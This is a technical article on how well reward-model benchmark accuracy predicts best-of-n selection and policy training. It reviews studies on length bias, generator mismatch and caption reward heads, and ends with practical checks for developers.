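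The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 102 Ties prompts count as much as the 495 Focus prompts. In the Ties domain, a reward model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one. It gets further credit if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

The responses in the selection test came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate good answers but not trained on preferences. It wrote 16 responses to each prompt in seven tasks: two in mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) and one each in programming (HumanEval+), instruction following (IFEval), reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard), factual questions (PopQA) and open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2). Each reward model picked one response per prompt from the same 16. The correlation of 0.87 is between a reward model's average over the six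 domains and its average over the seven tasks.

Scores in the Factuality domain correlated most closely with selection results. Scores in the mathematics domain predicted results on the mathematics and programming tasks especially well. The Focus and Ties domains had weaker correlations, and IFEval and PopQA were the hardest tasks to predict. Malik and colleagues note that results on IFEval and PopQA were also only weakly related to results on the other tasks, and that none of the seven tasks directly tests the skills behind Focus and Ties. Ties also had a weaker correlation because best-of-n selection needs only one correct answer at the top, so it makes no difference how evenly a reward model scores the rest.

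The 0.87 correlation is partly a result of averaging. If every domain and task had a correlation of only 0.5 with every other one, the average of six domains and the average of seven tasks would still have a correlation of 0.87, because averaging cancels much of the variation specific to each. For a developer who cares about a single task, the relationship will probably be weaker.

The choice of generator also helped. Malik and colleagues tried stronger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but more of their 16 responses were correct, which left less for a reward model to improve. Results on the different tasks then stopped correlating even with one another, so the team chose a weaker generator. This is reasonable for comparing reward models, but the benchmark may predict much less about selection from a generator that already does well on the task.

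### How often would the higher score win?

The arcsine formula that links correlation to pairwise accuracy also works for pairs of reward models, if benchmark scores and selection results are jointly normal. With a correlation of 0.87, the reward model with the higher benchmark score would select better in 84% of random pairs. The probability is 89% if its lead is one standard deviation of the benchmark scores, but 60% if its lead is only a fifth of a standard deviation. Developers usually choose among the top few entries on a leaderboard, where the leads are small.

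Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, works out how bad the choice could be if the correlation is all one knows. With K candidates, a correlation r guarantees something only if

1 − r² < 2.92/K.

With 113 candidates and r below 0.987, the candidate with the highest benchmark score could in principle be the worst of all, because one badly misplaced reward model hardly changes the correlation. Viola stresses that this is a worst case, not a probability. Under the joint-normal assumption, the top scorer among 113 would on average be only a third of a standard deviation behind the true best. The worst case is still a useful warning, since a developer picks one reward model, not the average of many.

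### Leaving out the worst reward models

A correlation also depends on how widely the reward models differ, and any sensible benchmark can identify a very poor one. Malik and colleagues published separate results for 17 reward models they had trained, including three poor ones trained on deliberately reversed preferences. The worst scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2, where guessing would score about 25, and the responses it selected averaged 20.8 on the seven tasks. Responses selected by most of the other models averaged between 50 and 56.

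The 17 reward models also have scores on four other benchmarks. RM-Bench reuses prompts from the original RewardBench but varies the style and length of the responses. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has one part with checkable answers and another with human votes. The table gives each benchmark's correlation with the best-of-16 average, calculated from the published scores.

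| Benchmark | All 17 reward models | Without the three lowest |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.99 | 0.88 |

With all 17 reward models included, every benchmark appears to predict selection very well. Without the three lowest models, RewardBench 2's correlation drops to 0.66, so it would order about 73% of random pairs correctly. The differences between benchmarks in the last column are uncertain, because with 14 models a correlation of 0.66 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.9. The table therefore doesn't establish that RM-Bench is a better predictor than RewardBench 2.

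Two reward models explain much of the original RewardBench's low figure. Malik and colleagues trained both only on preference pairs from Skywork, a collection curated to produce high scores on existing benchmarks. Of the 17 reward models, these two ranked fourth and fifth on RewardBench but only 12th and 14th in best-of-n selection. A benchmark is likely to overrate reward models whose training data was chosen to raise scores on it.

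RMB's best-of-n test uses real users' prompts, with labels from AI judges. In Liu and colleagues' published scores, the seven Skywork V2 models, all trained on the same data, rank in the same order on this test as on RewardBench 2, except that two adjacent models swap places. The earlier Skywork model, trained on different data, beat three of the V2 models on RewardBench 2 but came last on RMB's test by ten points. The choice of benchmark may hardly matter when models differ only in size and base model, but it can matter a great deal when their training data differ too.

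The results of Malik and colleagues also allow a rough estimate of how much a larger reward model would improve best-of-n selection. With the same training data, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 76.1 on RewardBench 2, and one built on the 8B version scored 72.8. For Tulu 3 SFT, the 70B and 8B scores were 72.2 and 68.2. Among the 14 better reward models, each extra point on the benchmark was associated with about a quarter of a point in the selection average. If larger models follow the same trend, a nearly ninefold increase in size would add about one point to that average. This is only an extrapolation, because the 14 models are all the same size and differ in other ways.

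### Reward models with similar accuracy

The most detailed evidence against relying on accuracy comes from Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same pairs, with a different share of the labels reversed for each. Each model served in turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated 1,280 responses to each of 2,733 RewardBench prompts, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. They measured the share of the possible gain in gold score that each proxy achieved, where 0% is a random response and 100% is the gold model's own choice.

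Wen and colleagues call the relation between accuracy and this share weak, although the rank correlation of 0.75 is not especially low. Stronger evidence is that proxies with about the same accuracy achieved quite different shares. The most accurate proxy was also often not the best selector. Its average reciprocal rank was 0.63, where 1 would mean always first and 0.5 always second.

The number of samples may be part of the reason, since overoptimization has much more opportunity to appear with 1,280 samples than with the 16 in the RewardBench 2 study. With the gold model trained on clean labels, the gold score hardly fell for any proxy as n grew, but with the gold model that had 15% of its labels reversed, it eventually fell for nearly every proxy. The accuracies were similar in both cases, so they did not predict the fall.

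Wen and colleagues also compared several ways of measuring accuracy, to find out which best predicted selection.

Accuracy often predicted selection much better when both were measured on the same type of prompt. The rank correlation with selection on mathematics prompts was 0.61 for accuracy on mathematics prompts, but only 0.24 for accuracy on programming prompts. Accuracy on programming prompts was the best predictor of selection on programming prompts, at 0.72. The exception was easy chat prompts, where accuracy on harder chat prompts predicted selection better than accuracy on the easy ones. Rewording the prompts without changing their meaning had little effect.

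Accuracy predicted selection slightly better with more responses per prompt. Its rank correlation with selection was 0.64 with two responses per prompt and 0.66 with five, which form ten pairs. For a fixed total number of responses, collecting more responses per prompt was generally better than collecting more prompts. The same was true for a fixed number of human comparisons, although the benefit shrank quickly if the budget was small. A small selection test, in which each reward model picked the best of the five responses, also reached 0.67, but it was no more informative than ranking statistics from the same responses. Calibration, meaning how well the gaps between scores match the probability of being right, barely predicted selection (0.17).

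Accuracy predicted best-of-n results best when the test pairs matched a response of middling quality with a poor one. This is odd, because picking from 1,280 samples depends on the very best responses. Wen and colleagues suggest the reason is that best-of-n optimises less strongly than reinforcement learning, for which pairs with a high-quality response were more predictive. Another possible reason is that two excellent responses have nearly the same gold score, so accuracy on such pairs is mostly noise.

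Wen and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied reward-model size instead of label noise. They trained reward models from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on the same data, and compared them with a series trained on growing portions of the data. Accuracy predicted selection performance considerably better in the series that varied size. They suspect this is because reward models trained on the same data resemble one another. Held-out accuracy may therefore be a better guide than the main experiment suggests when a developer is only choosing a reward model's size.

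### A correlation from six reward models

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. For each of 2,830 questions, a language model wrote one response that met the user's known requirements and another that deliberately ignored them. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the general-purpose models tested, reached 72% to 76% accuracy. To test best-of-n selection, a model with only 0.5 billion parameters wrote 16 responses per question, and an AI judge checked the responses that the reward models selected against the user's requirements.

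For Ma and colleagues' benchmark, the rank correlation between accuracy and best-of-n selection was 0.26, compared with 0.09 for two older benchmarks of personal preference. They present this as evidence that their benchmark is a better predictor, but the figures come from only six reward models.

| Reward model | Average benchmark accuracy | Rank on benchmark | Best-of-16 score | Rank in selection |
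|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 1 | 0.226 | 1 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 2 | 0.187 | 5 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 3 | 0.190 | 3 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 4 | 0.190 | 4 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 5 | 0.179 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 6 | 0.219 | 2 |

If benchmark rank were unrelated to selection, six reward models would still produce a correlation of 0.26 or more about a third of the time. Removing InternLM2 1.8B, which ranked last on the benchmark and second in selection, would raise the correlation to 0.70. The three Skywork models had almost identical selection scores, so their selection order is close to arbitrary.

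Ma and colleagues argue that the rankings are robust because each accuracy is measured on roughly a thousand pairs per domain. That makes each accuracy fairly precise, but the study still compares only six reward models, so it is weak evidence in either direction. Still, larger reward models were no better at selection within either family, and the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model did worst of all.

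The mismatch in quality between the test pairs and the samples may have contributed. Human raters gave even the deliberately unsuitable responses in the benchmark at least 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. The 0.5-billion-parameter generator was much weaker, averaging about 0.14 out of 1 before selection. A reward model that can tell two good responses apart may not be especially good at picking the best of 16 poor ones.

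### Poor selectors in the right order

PPE avoids this mismatch by testing reward models on many responses from one generator. Frick and colleagues collected 32 responses to each of 2,555 questions from five tests with checkable answers: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (programming) and IFEval. For each question, one of four language models wrote all 32 responses. The researchers generally dropped questions on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct.

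Athene 70B had the highest average accuracy, 69%, on pairs with one correct and one wrong response. Its 8-billion-parameter version averaged 62%. Nemotron, with 340 billion parameters, averaged 61%, the same as an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. On GPQA, the most accurate reward model reached only 59%. On MBPP-Plus, accuracy ranged from 44% for InternLM2 7B, which is worse than guessing, to 74% for OffsetBias, an 8-billion-parameter model.

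Viola reanalysed these data for 14 reward models on five tests, giving 70 cases. One of the 14 is a baseline that favours longer responses. Each reward model picked one of the 32 responses to every question. Viola compared these picks with always returning the same sample number, such as the 17th response to every question. The reward model did worse in 30 of the 70 cases.

The 30 failures include reward models that were slightly better than random selection as well as some that were worse, because Viola compared them with whichever of the 32 sample numbers turned out best in hindsight. The sample numbers have no meaning, so using a fixed number chosen in advance is equivalent to picking at random. But on about 500 questions, the luckiest of 32 numbers can beat the average by up to about 4.6 percentage points.

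The same reanalysis also found that reward models with higher pairwise accuracy usually picked wrong answers less often. Viola ranked the 14 reward models on both measures within each of five tests, and the median Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.86. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so 0.86 means that accuracy put about 93% of pairs of reward models in the right order.

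The two findings fit together because one is about how good the reward models are and the other is about their order. Suppose that half of the responses are correct, and that the scores of correct and wrong responses follow bell curves of equal width. Reward models with pairwise accuracies of 52%, 55% and 60% would then pick a correct response from 32 about 54%, 59% and 68% of the time. Accuracy predicts their order perfectly, but the 52% model would do no better than the luckiest sample number. Accuracy below 50%, as for InternLM2 7B on MBPP-Plus, is also a correct sign that selection may do harm. Frick and colleagues found that many reward models' results on this test got worse as the number of samples grew.

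The ordinary correlation between scores and correctness did less well, with a median tau of 0.64. It pools all the questions, so score differences between questions distort it, as they did in Landesberg's tests. When Viola calculated the correlation for each question separately and averaged the results, tau rose to 0.82, almost as high as for pairwise accuracy. So the advantage of pairwise accuracy comes mainly from comparing responses to the same question. In Viola's tests of machine-translation metrics, pairwise accuracy also tracked losses better than the pooled correlation, with a tau of 0.56 against 0.32.

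A tau of 0.86 is close to the highest one could expect, because the accuracy and selection results come from the same questions and responses, so chance features of the sample affect both. The 14 reward models also differ widely in quality, which makes them easier to rank. A developer who measures accuracy on one set of prompts and uses the reward model on another is likely to see less agreement.

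### Training is harder to predict than selection

Malik and colleagues also used their 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT by reinforcement learning, and the benchmark was much less useful for predicting the results. Nine of the reward models scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them were almost equally good, averaging 59.5 to 60.7 on nine tasks, up from 54.1 before training. The three reward models trained on reversed preferences produced worse policies, so the benchmark was still useful for identifying reward models that failed.

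The other five reward models scored 65.6 to 72.9 on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them averaged only 54.5 to 58.5. Three were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had been post-trained differently from the Tulu policy. The other two were built on a Tulu model, but their preference data covered different prompts from those used in the reinforcement learning. The reward model that did best in best-of-n selection, with an average of 56.4, was one of the three built on Llama, but its policy averaged only 54.5.

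Using a reward model from a different lineage than the policy evidently did no harm in selection. One plausible reason is that training, unlike selection, can push a policy towards unusual responses that a mismatched reward model scores inaccurately. Wen and colleagues likewise found that accuracy predicted the results of selection (rank correlation 0.75) better than those of training (0.61).

Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to choose training pairs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then had people compare the resulting models in 12,190 votes. Accuracy on PPE's human votes best predicted the outcome, while scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with it. The model trained with the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron came last of the nine.

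### Should the test pairs come from the developer's own generator?

The evidence looks contradictory. Razin and colleagues found that ranking five reward models by accuracy on public pairs gave almost the reverse of their order on the generator's own samples. But Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted selection slightly worse when the test pairs came from the generator's own responses (0.64) than when they came from other language models (0.68 to 0.70).

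The difference probably comes from how the reward models were trained. Wen and colleagues' models differed only in the share of reversed labels in their training data. Noisier labels are likely to make a reward model worse at judging responses from any model, which almost any set of test pairs will show. Razin and colleagues' reward models were trained on different kinds of responses, so each was better at judging the kind it had seen. The two Skywork-trained models in the RewardBench 2 study fit this explanation. They did worse in selection than other Tulu-based models that had lower benchmark scores but whose training data included the generator's own responses.

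A developer comparing reward models from different teams is usually in the second situation, because the models' training data differ in unknown ways. It is then worth testing the finalists on the generator's own samples, but a direct best-of-n comparison needs many prompts. If exactly one of two reward models picks a correct answer on 20% of prompts, the estimated difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 2 percentage points with 500 prompts and 1 point with 2,000. Pairwise accuracy uses every correct and wrong response in each batch instead of only the selected one, so it can often detect a difference with fewer prompts.

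## When does a more accurate reward model choose worse responses?

A more accurate reward model can choose worse responses when it relies on a cue that works on the test pairs but not on the generator's samples. Suppose that length and quality correlate at 0.8 in the test pairs but are unrelated among the samples. Under the joint-normal model, a reward model that measures only length would order 80% of the test pairs correctly, but selecting with it would not raise expected quality. A reward model whose scores correlate at 0.6 with quality in both the test pairs and the samples would order 70% of the pairs correctly, but using it to pick from 16 samples would raise expected quality by about 1.1 standard deviations.

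Real reversals are messier than this, and some are small enough to be chance.

### Better on RM-Bench, worse at picking code

In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) further trained Skywork V2 reward models with 1.7 billion, 4 billion and 8 billion parameters for programming, using about 52,600 preference pairs. To make the pairs, they ran a Qwen3 model's programs against each problem's tests and preferred programs that passed every test to programs that failed any. To test selection, they had a 7-billion-parameter coding model write eight programs for each problem in four benchmarks. The last column of the table gives the average percentage of problems for which the reward model selected a correct program.

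| Reward model | RM-Bench, all subjects | RM-Bench, code only | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScaler 1.7B | 78.8 | 73.1 | 38.2 |
| CodeScaler 4B | 82.9 | 76.3 | 39.8 |
| CodeScaler 8B | 84.1 | 76.9 | 44.2 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 81.5 | 73.6 | 41.2 |
| AceCodeRM 7B | 72.2 | 66.9 | 40.5 |

Among the three CodeScaler models, larger models always score higher on RM-Bench and select correct programs more often. However, the 4-billion-parameter CodeScaler model scores 1.4 points higher on RM-Bench than the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model but selects correct programs 1.4 points less often.

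RM-Bench covers chat, mathematics and safety as well as code, but these other subjects can't fully explain the mismatch. CodeScaler leads Skywork in code too, by 2.7 points, though its lead in mathematics is larger (4.0 points).

The reversal may be due to chance, since the difference between the two averages probably has a standard error of slightly over one point. The paper also gives two best-of-8 averages for the 8-billion-parameter CodeScaler model, 44.2 and 42.9, on what appears to be the same test, and the gap between them is almost as large as the reversal.

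AceCodeRM, another team's reward model for code, is a more convincing case. It scores more than 10 points below the 4-billion-parameter CodeScaler model on RM-Bench and 9 points below it on the code part, yet it selects responses about equally well. An accuracy gap that large should have produced a clear difference in selection. The two models were trained on different programs, and RM-Bench's code pairs may be more similar to CodeScaler's training data than to the generator's samples. Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

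### The best caption selector was a poor judge

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, found a larger reversal with reward models that score text about images. Each one is a linear head on a middle layer of a Qwen3-VL vision-language model, whose own parameters stay fixed. The researchers trained heads on three kinds of pairs:

- a caption from the web and an edited copy, in which a red fence might become a blue one
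- a right and a wrong output from the generator, as judged by automatic checks
- a human-written caption and the generator's caption for the same image, with the human one preferred

The heads then chose among 16 captions per image from generators with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues measured how many of the selected captions mentioned an object that was not in the image. The table shows their results averaged over both generators and two sets of 500 prompts. "Greedy" is the single caption the generator writes by always taking the most likely next token.

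| How the caption was chosen | Accuracy on VL-RewardBench | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|
| Head trained on edited captions, 8B | 68.2% | 39.7% |
| Head trained on the generator's outputs, 2B | 61.5% | 32.1% |
| Head trained to prefer human captions, 2B | not given | 42.3% |
| At random | – | 39.1% |
| Greedy | – | 37.1% |
| Perfect selection | – | 7.7% |

The head trained on edited captions was almost 7 points more accurate on the benchmark and used a model four times as large, but its choices were no better than random ones. The head trained on the generator's outputs achieved 22% of the possible gain over random selection. Some of this gain may be because its training pairs came from the same pools of captions it later chose from. When Li and colleagues left one image set out of training, the head still beat greedy captions on that set by 4.1 points, about two-thirds of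 its original advantage.

The likely cause is that the first head learned to detect edits, and none of the generator's 16 captions is an edited copy of another. When the researchers added edited copies to the samples, the heads scored the original above its copy at least 93% of the time. But the difference in score was small compared with the spread among the other captions, so it rarely affected which caption scored highest. Detecting edits helps more on VL-RewardBench, because its pairs contain the kind of error that an edit produces.

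For both generators and both image sets, the head trained to prefer human captions picked captions that mention absent objects more often than chance. Li and colleagues conclude that it had learned to tell human authors from machines, which is useless when a machine wrote every candidate. The head was also right on only 36% of pairs in another benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench, where guessing would give 50%, so this is not really a case of a more accurate reward model choosing worse responses. A developer who saw that score would have had reason not to use the head. Testing it on more pairs of human and machine captions would not have revealed the problem, because it had learned to tell those apart.

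The caption result is limited because the same automatic check labelled the training captions and measured the outcome. The check looks only for objects on a fixed list, and a caption can pass by describing less of the image. The reversal also appeared only for captions. On questions with checkable answers, the head trained on the generator's outputs selected about as well as the 8-billion-parameter head trained on edited captions.

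Training on the generator's outputs doesn't have to lower benchmark accuracy. At 4 billion parameters, a head trained first on edited captions and then on the generator's outputs scored 69.0% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 68.0% for one trained on edited captions alone.

### When length passes for correctness

Length can inflate pairwise accuracy on text in the same way. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) built two sets of answer pairs from grade-school mathematics problems. The first set pairs a correct answer of about 171 words with a wrong one of about 184. In the second, a language model padded the correct answer to about 477 words. They tested five reward models on both sets, then had each model pick from 64 answers that a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote for each of 807 other problems.

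| Reward model | Accuracy, ordinary length | Accuracy, padded correct answer | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 26.4 | 32.8% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 69.8 | 65.8% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 85.4 | 71.9% |
| Malik and colleagues' Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 79.8 | 71.5% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 89.4 | 68.3% |

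DeBERTa, an older reward model, is the most accurate of the five on the padded pairs and by far the worst at selection. It gives higher scores to long answers, and in those pairs the long answer is always correct. On pairs of ordinary length, it does no better than guessing.

To confirm the cause, Fein and colleagues removed the model's information about length. They averaged the hidden representations of long answers and of short ones and took the difference as a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then replaced each hidden representation h with

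h − (p · h)p,

which has no component in that direction. DeBERTa's accuracy on the padded pairs fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, so length had accounted for nearly all of its apparent skill. Its accuracy in selection rose only from 32.8% to 36.4%. Removing a bad cue can't give a reward model the ability to recognise a correct answer.

The reward model by Malik and colleagues has the opposite bias. Its accuracy drops by 25 points when the correct answer is padded, and removing the length direction recovers most of that loss. But the same correction barely changes its selection accuracy, from 71.5% to 71.3%. The 64 samples probably vary much less in length than the padded pairs, so the bias has little effect on which one is chosen. A large bias on artificial pairs is therefore a reason to check selection, but it doesn't show that the model selects worse responses.

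The table also contains a reversal that length doesn't explain. The Skywork Llama model scores highest on RewardBench 2, 4 points above the Qwen3 model of the same size, but it selects correct answers 3.6 points less often. That gap is probably larger than chance would produce on 807 problems. Removing the length direction raised the Llama model's rate of correct selections only from 68.3% to 68.5%. A simpler explanation is that RewardBench 2 averages over many subjects and this model is comparatively weak at grade-school mathematics. On the ordinary-length pairs, it is the least accurate of the three 8-billion-parameter models.

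The five reward models rank in almost the same order by accuracy on those ordinary-length pairs as they do by selection. The exception is that the smallest Skywork model is more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model but does 2.5 points worse at selection. This may be because different generators wrote the pairs and the samples, but a gap of that size could also be chance.

CodeScaler may also have a length bias. Zhu and colleagues examined 347 cases in which the highest-scoring program failed but another program for the same problem passed. The failed programs were 28% longer than the correct programs that CodeScaler scored highest in other sets of samples. This comparison is weak because the failures may come from harder problems, which tend to need longer programs. A hand-picked example is clearer because it compares two programs for the same problem, which was to count the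 swaps needed to move all the black balls in a row to the right. A correct program of 278 characters scored 4.0, while a program of 661 characters that moved them to the left scored 7.5.

### Correcting length across prompts instead of within them

Correcting for length can make selection worse. Fein and colleagues tested an earlier method by Huang and colleagues that removes the relationship between length and score across a whole dataset. On open-ended prompts, it lowered the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

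Only the second figure matters for best-of-n. On the mathematics problems, the dataset-wide correction lowered average selection accuracy from 62.1% to 61.2%, while removing the length direction raised it to 62.8%. Most of the loss came from one reward model, whose accuracy fell by 3.6 points. A developer who measured length bias only across prompts would have concluded that the dataset-wide correction was working, even though it made selection worse.

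### Familiar style and unfamiliar wording

Reward models also respond to the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how probable a response was under one language model compared with nine others, then checked whether typical responses got higher scores. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to responses typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. Averaged over all ten language models, the correlations were only about 0.1 in magnitude. When the two responses in a test pair come from different language models, this tendency can raise accuracy if the favoured model writes the better responses. It should help less in best-of-n selection, where one generator writes every candidate, but the researchers did not test this directly.

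Razin and colleagues give a more extreme example in their work on implicit reward models. An implicit reward model has no scalar head. It scores a response by how much more probable the response has become under the trained language model than under the original one:

r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π is the trained model, π₀ is the original and β is a constant. The researchers trained implicit and ordinary reward models to prefer four stock sentences that express agreement over four that express disagreement. Both kinds had perfect accuracy on these sentences, even with new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the sentences, the ordinary reward models still had perfect accuracy, but the implicit ones fell to 2%.

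An accuracy of 2% is far below chance and means that the implicit models nearly always preferred disagreement. Training had raised the probability of specific words, which can lower the probability of other words that would fit in the same place, including those in a paraphrase. Razin and colleagues did not test selection, but if a generator phrased its responses in the new way, best-of-n with such a reward model would almost always return a response of the wrong kind when one was available. The experiment exaggerates what would happen with varied data because it used only eight stock sentences in training.

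### Less accurate judges that trained better policies

The nearest evidence on generative judges comes from policy training rather than best-of-n selection. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* uses a 32-billion-parameter judge as its gold standard, fine-tuned to predict which of two Reddit stories got more votes. This judge was correct on 79% of held-out pairs. Smaller judges, of 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, were then trained on its labels. At every size, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge on fixed pairs more often than judges that answered directly.

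Each judge then supervised a policy. The policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and training made the preferred story more probable relative to the other. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the judge that answered directly reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. The average gap was 126 Elo points, so the gold judge would prefer the better policy's stories about 67% of the time. In five of the eight settings, the gap exceeded the uncertainty in the ratings.

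The same thing happened within a single training run. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters reached 79.2% accuracy after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but training with the earlier version produced a better policy. One possible reason is that the fixed pairs contain stories by people, whereas the judge has to compare stories by a policy that keeps changing. Ordinary overoptimization occurred in another run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, where the judge's rating of the policy kept rising while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

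Larger judges still helped. Based on a fitted formula, each doubling of judge size added about 136 Elo points for direct judges and 116 for reasoning judges. The exact gains are uncertain because the formula has six coefficients and was fitted to only 16 runs.

These results depend heavily on the gold judge. Like the direct judges, it answers directly and comes from the Qwen3 family, so it may share their preferences. A high gold rating doesn't guarantee good writing, since 94% of the stories by one highly rated policy opened with the same line. A different judge, with 235 billion parameters, compared stories from two of the settings and preferred the policy trained with the direct judge in 42 of 80 cases, which is inconclusive. The experiments cover only creative writing, and the two kinds of judge differ in training method as well as in whether they reason.

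*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* does not test best-of-n, and the CodeScaler results are a reason not to extend the finding to it. Zhu and colleagues also used their reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter policy. The policy averaged 35.4 on the four coding benchmarks when trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter CodeScaler model, and 32.0 when trained with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and the same safeguards against invalid code. In best-of-8 selection, Skywork instead led by 3 points.

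### Three checks before use

A developer can catch most of these failures with a few hundred prompts and samples from the generator that will actually be used.

**Accuracy should be measured on the generator's own samples.** The test should compare responses to the same prompt, with their natural lengths and wording. This would have revealed DeBERTa's weakness, because correct answers sampled from one generator aren't padded. It would probably also have revealed the weakness of the caption head that had learned to detect edits. The prompts should be new to the reward model. Zhu and colleagues report that their 8-billion-parameter model ranks the correct program above the incorrect one in 87.9% of pairs, but the problems come from the set used to build its training pairs, so its accuracy on new problems may be lower.

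**It is best to test selection at the n that will be used.** Pairwise accuracy on the generator's samples is a selection test with n = 2, and a reward model that does well there can still fail at n = 64 if it makes rare but extreme errors. When people judge the responses, they need to judge only the selected ones. With 300 prompts and 64 samples for each, a test at n = 4, 16 and 64 needs at most 900 judgments per reward model, even though the pool has 19,200 responses. If an automatic check can label the whole pool, averaging over many random subsets gives a more precise result.

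**Comparing the selected response with a random one shows whether selection helped.** Zhu and colleagues found that CodeScaler's top-scoring program was correct 79.8% of the time in one test, but we can't tell what selection added without knowing how often a random program was correct. Selection can also make results worse. When Li and colleagues used a head trained only on captions to choose among 12 generated images, its choices met the prompt's requirements 6.5 points less often than random ones (95% confidence interval: 1.6 to 11.6 points).

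A reward model that is only slightly better than random choice could still waste computation. In the caption experiment, greedy captions were 2 points better than random ones and required no selection.

Changing the generator is a reason to repeat all three checks. On 500 difficult questions about images, Li and colleagues compared heads of 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, both trained on edited captions. The larger head picked correct answers 2.0 points more often when the generator had 2 billion parameters, but 3.6 points less often when it had 8 billion. 500 questions are too few to make either difference conclusive, but a developer who had tested only with the smaller generator would have seen no sign that the larger head might do worse with the larger generator.
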